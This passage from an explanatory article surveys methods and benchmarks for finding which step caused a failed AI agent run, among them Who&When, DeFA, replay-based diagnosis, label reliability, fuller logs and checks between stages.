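| Different framing | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Clearer prose | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

If success means satisfying one particular reader, the decisive error depends on which reader that is. If it means satisfying at least two of the readers, no single correction is enough, so the run has no decisive error even though everyone agrees that it failed. The company could settle this by requiring that the report recommend whether to enter the market. The framing would then be the decisive error only because the company chose that requirement.

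### Searching a long run

A developer can try every step of a five-step run, but many runs have dozens of steps. Most methods therefore have a language model read the log. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, introduced three ways to do this:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads from the beginning and judges after each step whether the decisive error has happened.
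- **By halves:** the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on.

Searching a 64-step run by halves takes only six questions, but one wrong answer sends the search to the wrong part of the log. If each answer has an independent 90% chance of being right, all six will be right about 53% of the time.

In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on Who&When with the same model, GLM-5.2. Their own method first maps which earlier results each step used, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects.

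| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| By halves | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| *DeFA* | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

A model that reads the whole log usually gets close to the step that caused the failure but seldom identifies the exact one. The map of dependencies seems to help most with finding the exact step. In one run, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, another agent compared two rankings at step 16, and step 19 reported that they shared five films when they actually shared six. The retrieved table included the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, so the error was in the comparison at step 16.

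A model that reads a log to find the cause of a failure may also pick a step that came after the actual mistake. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain that one plausible but wrong action can lead to a series of error messages and failed retries that look much worse than the action itself.

Replaying a failed run with a correction tests a diagnosis directly. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), 13 models diagnosed 62 failures in the simulated back office of an online shop. Each model chose one step and a replacement action, and the original agent then continued from there five times. As a placebo, Canale and Soulis also replayed the agent's own action five times. They subtracted the placebo success rate from the success rate with the replacement, to exclude recoveries that would have happened anyway. Grok 4.7 had the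 largest gain, 51 percentage points, but no pairwise difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Replay depends on restoring the earlier state exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states in an environment where tools failed at random. Replays from these states differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when tools failed. Saving that position as well made all 24 replays match. The final outcomes had matched even without it, so a developer who compared only outcomes would have missed the problem. The experiment used a fixed program in place of a language model, so it doesn't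 show how much such differences would change an agent's behaviour.

### Accuracy since 2025

The original Who&When results were poor. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes accuracies of 51–54% for identifying the responsible agent and 12.5–13.5% for identifying the exact step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports step accuracy separately for the benchmark's two parts, which contain 126 runs by teams that an algorithm assembled and 58 longer runs by a team that people designed.

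| Method | Exact step, algorithm-built teams | Exact step, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|
| Original results, 2025 | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| *ReCast* | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompting only | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompting only | 46.0% | 39.3% |

The last two rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Their percentages fit test sets of 63 and 28 runs, so the 39.3% is probably 11 of 28 runs. If so, Terra found the exact step in 43 of the 91 runs across both sets, or 47%. *DeFA*'s 52.7% on the full benchmark is higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance. *DeFA* identified the responsible agent in 72.3% of runs, about the same as the 71% that Claude Opus 5 achieved with prompting alone. Current methods find the exact step in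 roughly half of these runs, and newer models account for much of the improvement.

Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark built by inserting an error into successful runs and keeping those that then failed. *DeFA* found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 text runs, and *ReCast* found it in 91.4% of its test runs after training on other runs from the same benchmark. The inserted errors seem easier to find, since GLM-5.2 scored 69.7% just by reading the whole log at once. The runs are also short, averaging about six steps in the text portion.

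A method can score well at locating failures without reading the log. In the customer-service runs that Naagarajan and Streif studied, always naming the last step matched the label 67–96% of the time. When they replayed 596 failures, only 66 had a step that made success impossible. In the others, the agent stopped too early, for example by handing the customer to a human without finishing the task. With no ruinous step to label in these runs, their convention was to label the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end.

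### What the labels measure

By definition, identifying a decisive error requires replaying the run, but many labels come from reading it instead. For *ReCast*'s training data, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each read 1,496 failed runs and named the decisive step in every one.

| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 766 | 51% |
| Two of three agreed | 346 | 23% |
| Needed manual review | 384 | 26% |

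Unanimity here means that all the valid answers agree, so some of the 766 labels may come from fewer than three judges. The judges could also share a mistake, such as preferring the first visible error message.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested such labels against restarts. They restarted the agent from different points in 47 failed attempts at coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an average of 331 times per attempt, to measure its chance of success at each point. They defined the decisive step as the one where that chance dropped most. In the retailer's example, this is step 3, which accounts for 70 of the 80 percentage points lost.

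Four judge models gave 188 answers about the 47 runs but named the decisive step in only seven. At 107 of the 162 steps they named, the agent's measured chance of success didn't fall. A human annotator did somewhat better, but the chance of success didn't fall at five of the ten annotated steps tested. The choice of step matters to developers because restarting at the point chosen from the measurements raised expected success from 44% to 57%, while restarting at a step a judge named didn't help.

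These figures probably understate how well the judges do. Many measurements used as few as 16 restarts on each side of a step, and with that few, a real fall from 50% to 40% would show up as no fall about a third of the time. The judges were also looking for the first mistake, which need not cause the largest drop. The study covers only tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, so it leaves out mistakes the agent nearly always makes. Canale and Soulis chose failures that the agent tended to repeat, and a correction can work on those even if restarts show no drop.

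Reading a log may still help identify what kind of problem occurred. *VERSE* (2026), which also replayed coding runs, found that reading identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step that caused it.

### Several defensible causes

People can disagree about what caused a failure even when the task's right answer is known. For the benchmark in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026), three experienced AI engineers read 289 runs and marked every step they thought contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. They disagreed partly because they had different ideas of a good approach. In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it is fine to start by writing code.

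The engineers could mark as many steps as they liked, so some of the disagreement may come from how strict each of them was. People seem to agree more when they have to name one decisive step and can see more of the run. Chen and colleagues' annotators named one step using complete logs and, before discussing any cases, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the responsible component. The two studies differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

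In and colleagues argue that models seemed bad at attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. When they compared ranked lists of steps from models and engineers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer runs, compared with 0.13 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect match. This shows that models can identify many of the steps that experts identify, but nobody replayed those steps to test whether correcting them would repair the run.

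Replay doesn't always identify a single cause. One of Canale and Soulis's agents had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, but failed because its email to him was missing or incomplete. The models that diagnosed the failure proposed corrections at three different steps.

| Correction | Successes with the correction | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|
| Step 34: look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
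| Step 42: refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Step 43: send a different email | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Changes at steps 34 and 43 both helped. The decisive error is at step 34 if three successes in five replays are enough to count as a repair, but at step 43 if nearly every replay has to succeed. The checker's criteria for this task are exact to the cent, but they don't determine how reliable a repair has to be. A clear success criterion is necessary for finding a decisive error, but it doesn't guarantee that there is only one.

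The attribution studies described here use tasks with known answers or automatic tests; In and colleagues leave creative tasks to future work. These studies therefore can't show how well anyone would trace the faults in the market report, because its readers disagree about both whether it succeeded and why.

### Fuller logs and checks between stages

Some disagreements arise because the log leaves out what an agent saw. If the retailer's log records only that the agent copied a wrong figure, a developer can't tell whether the agent misread the table or received an incorrect one. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of Who&When's runs, logs that record only outputs contain too little information to attribute the failure reliably.

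A benchmark from April 2026 contains 220 failed runs with complete logs, including each agent's instructions and inputs. Tests on these runs measured how accuracy changed with the amount of information a model had.

| Information available | Right component | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete log | 66% | 30% |
| Complete log, without the task's right answer | 59% | 26% |
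| Complete log and replay | 67% | 33% |

Complete logs made the largest difference. Replay improved accuracy in identifying the exact step by three percentage points, or about seven runs, which could be chance. Accuracy fell only a fairly small amount when the model wasn't given the right answer, perhaps because it still had the information that the run had failed.

Checks between stages can narrow the search further. In the retailer's example, a program could add up the copied 2024 figures and compare the sum with the table's own total. The check would fail right after step 3, before the agent had counted anything. In a 60-step run with a check after every 15 steps, the first failed check would leave 15 steps to search. This works only if the checks are sound, because if one misses an error, the developer will search a later stage than the one where the error occurred.

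*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) divides bug fixing into finding the right file, finding the right lines, writing the patch and verifying it, and assigns each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. If the final test fails because the agent edited the wrong file, the failure is assigned to the first stage. The market report could also be divided into stages. A program could check that every figure has a recent source, and the client could approve the question before the research starts. If Ben had approved the original framing, his later complaint would concern the instructions more than the agent's work.

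Adding a check can also change which component is blamed for a failure. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the point at which failure becomes inevitable. If an agent invents a fact and a verifier meant to catch such errors misses it, they attribute the failure to the verifier. Replaying the run with a correction would usually point to the agent instead, and a developer may need to fix both the agent and the verifier.

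A check made during the run also has to work without hindsight. Canale and Soulis had four models diagnose finished failures and also supervise the same runs live. When supervising, a model had one chance to replace an action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised success by 45 points after the fact but only 31 points live. The other three models showed no significant difference between the two conditions, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

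### Model, instructions, tools or grader

Finding the step where a run went wrong isn't enough to determine what to repair. The retailer could have received the answer 11 for any of four reasons.

| Source of the error | What happened | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It copied the wrong figure from a correct table | Correct that step and replay |
| Instructions | The request didn't say whether online sales count | Clarify the request and start again |
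| Tool | The database returned an outdated table | Replace the tool's output and continue |
| Grader | The answer key includes a shop that has closed | Check the key against the accounts |

Checking the grader first makes sense because every other test relies on it. Suppose 11 is right and the answer key is wrong, as often happens in published benchmarks. A replay could still turn "failure" into "success" by making the agent count the closed shop, and the developer would then change a step that was correct. A noisy grader causes a similar problem because its verdict may change between replays even when the answer stays the same.

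Faults in the instructions are easy to mistake for faults in the model. If the agent leaves out online sales, correcting that step makes the run succeed, even if the agent made a reasonable choice about an ambiguous request. To check for this, the developer could give the same request to several people or unrelated models. If many of them also leave out online sales, the wording is a more likely cause, and changing the model may not help.

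Attribution benchmarks often exclude errors from tools. Jin and colleagues consider only the model's actions, so they dropped two Who&When runs in which the labelled error was the output of a computer terminal. Canale and Soulis excluded runs that ended because of technical faults such as failed connections. These choices make the scores easier to interpret, but a deployed agent will also encounter these failures.

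An agent can also inherit a problem from earlier work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, an experiment in which coding agents fixed a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from a correct copy of the code, and 36.5% when they built on code left by earlier attempts. ChainSWE attributed 48% of the later failures to the inherited code, a cause that a log of only the latest attempt might not reveal.
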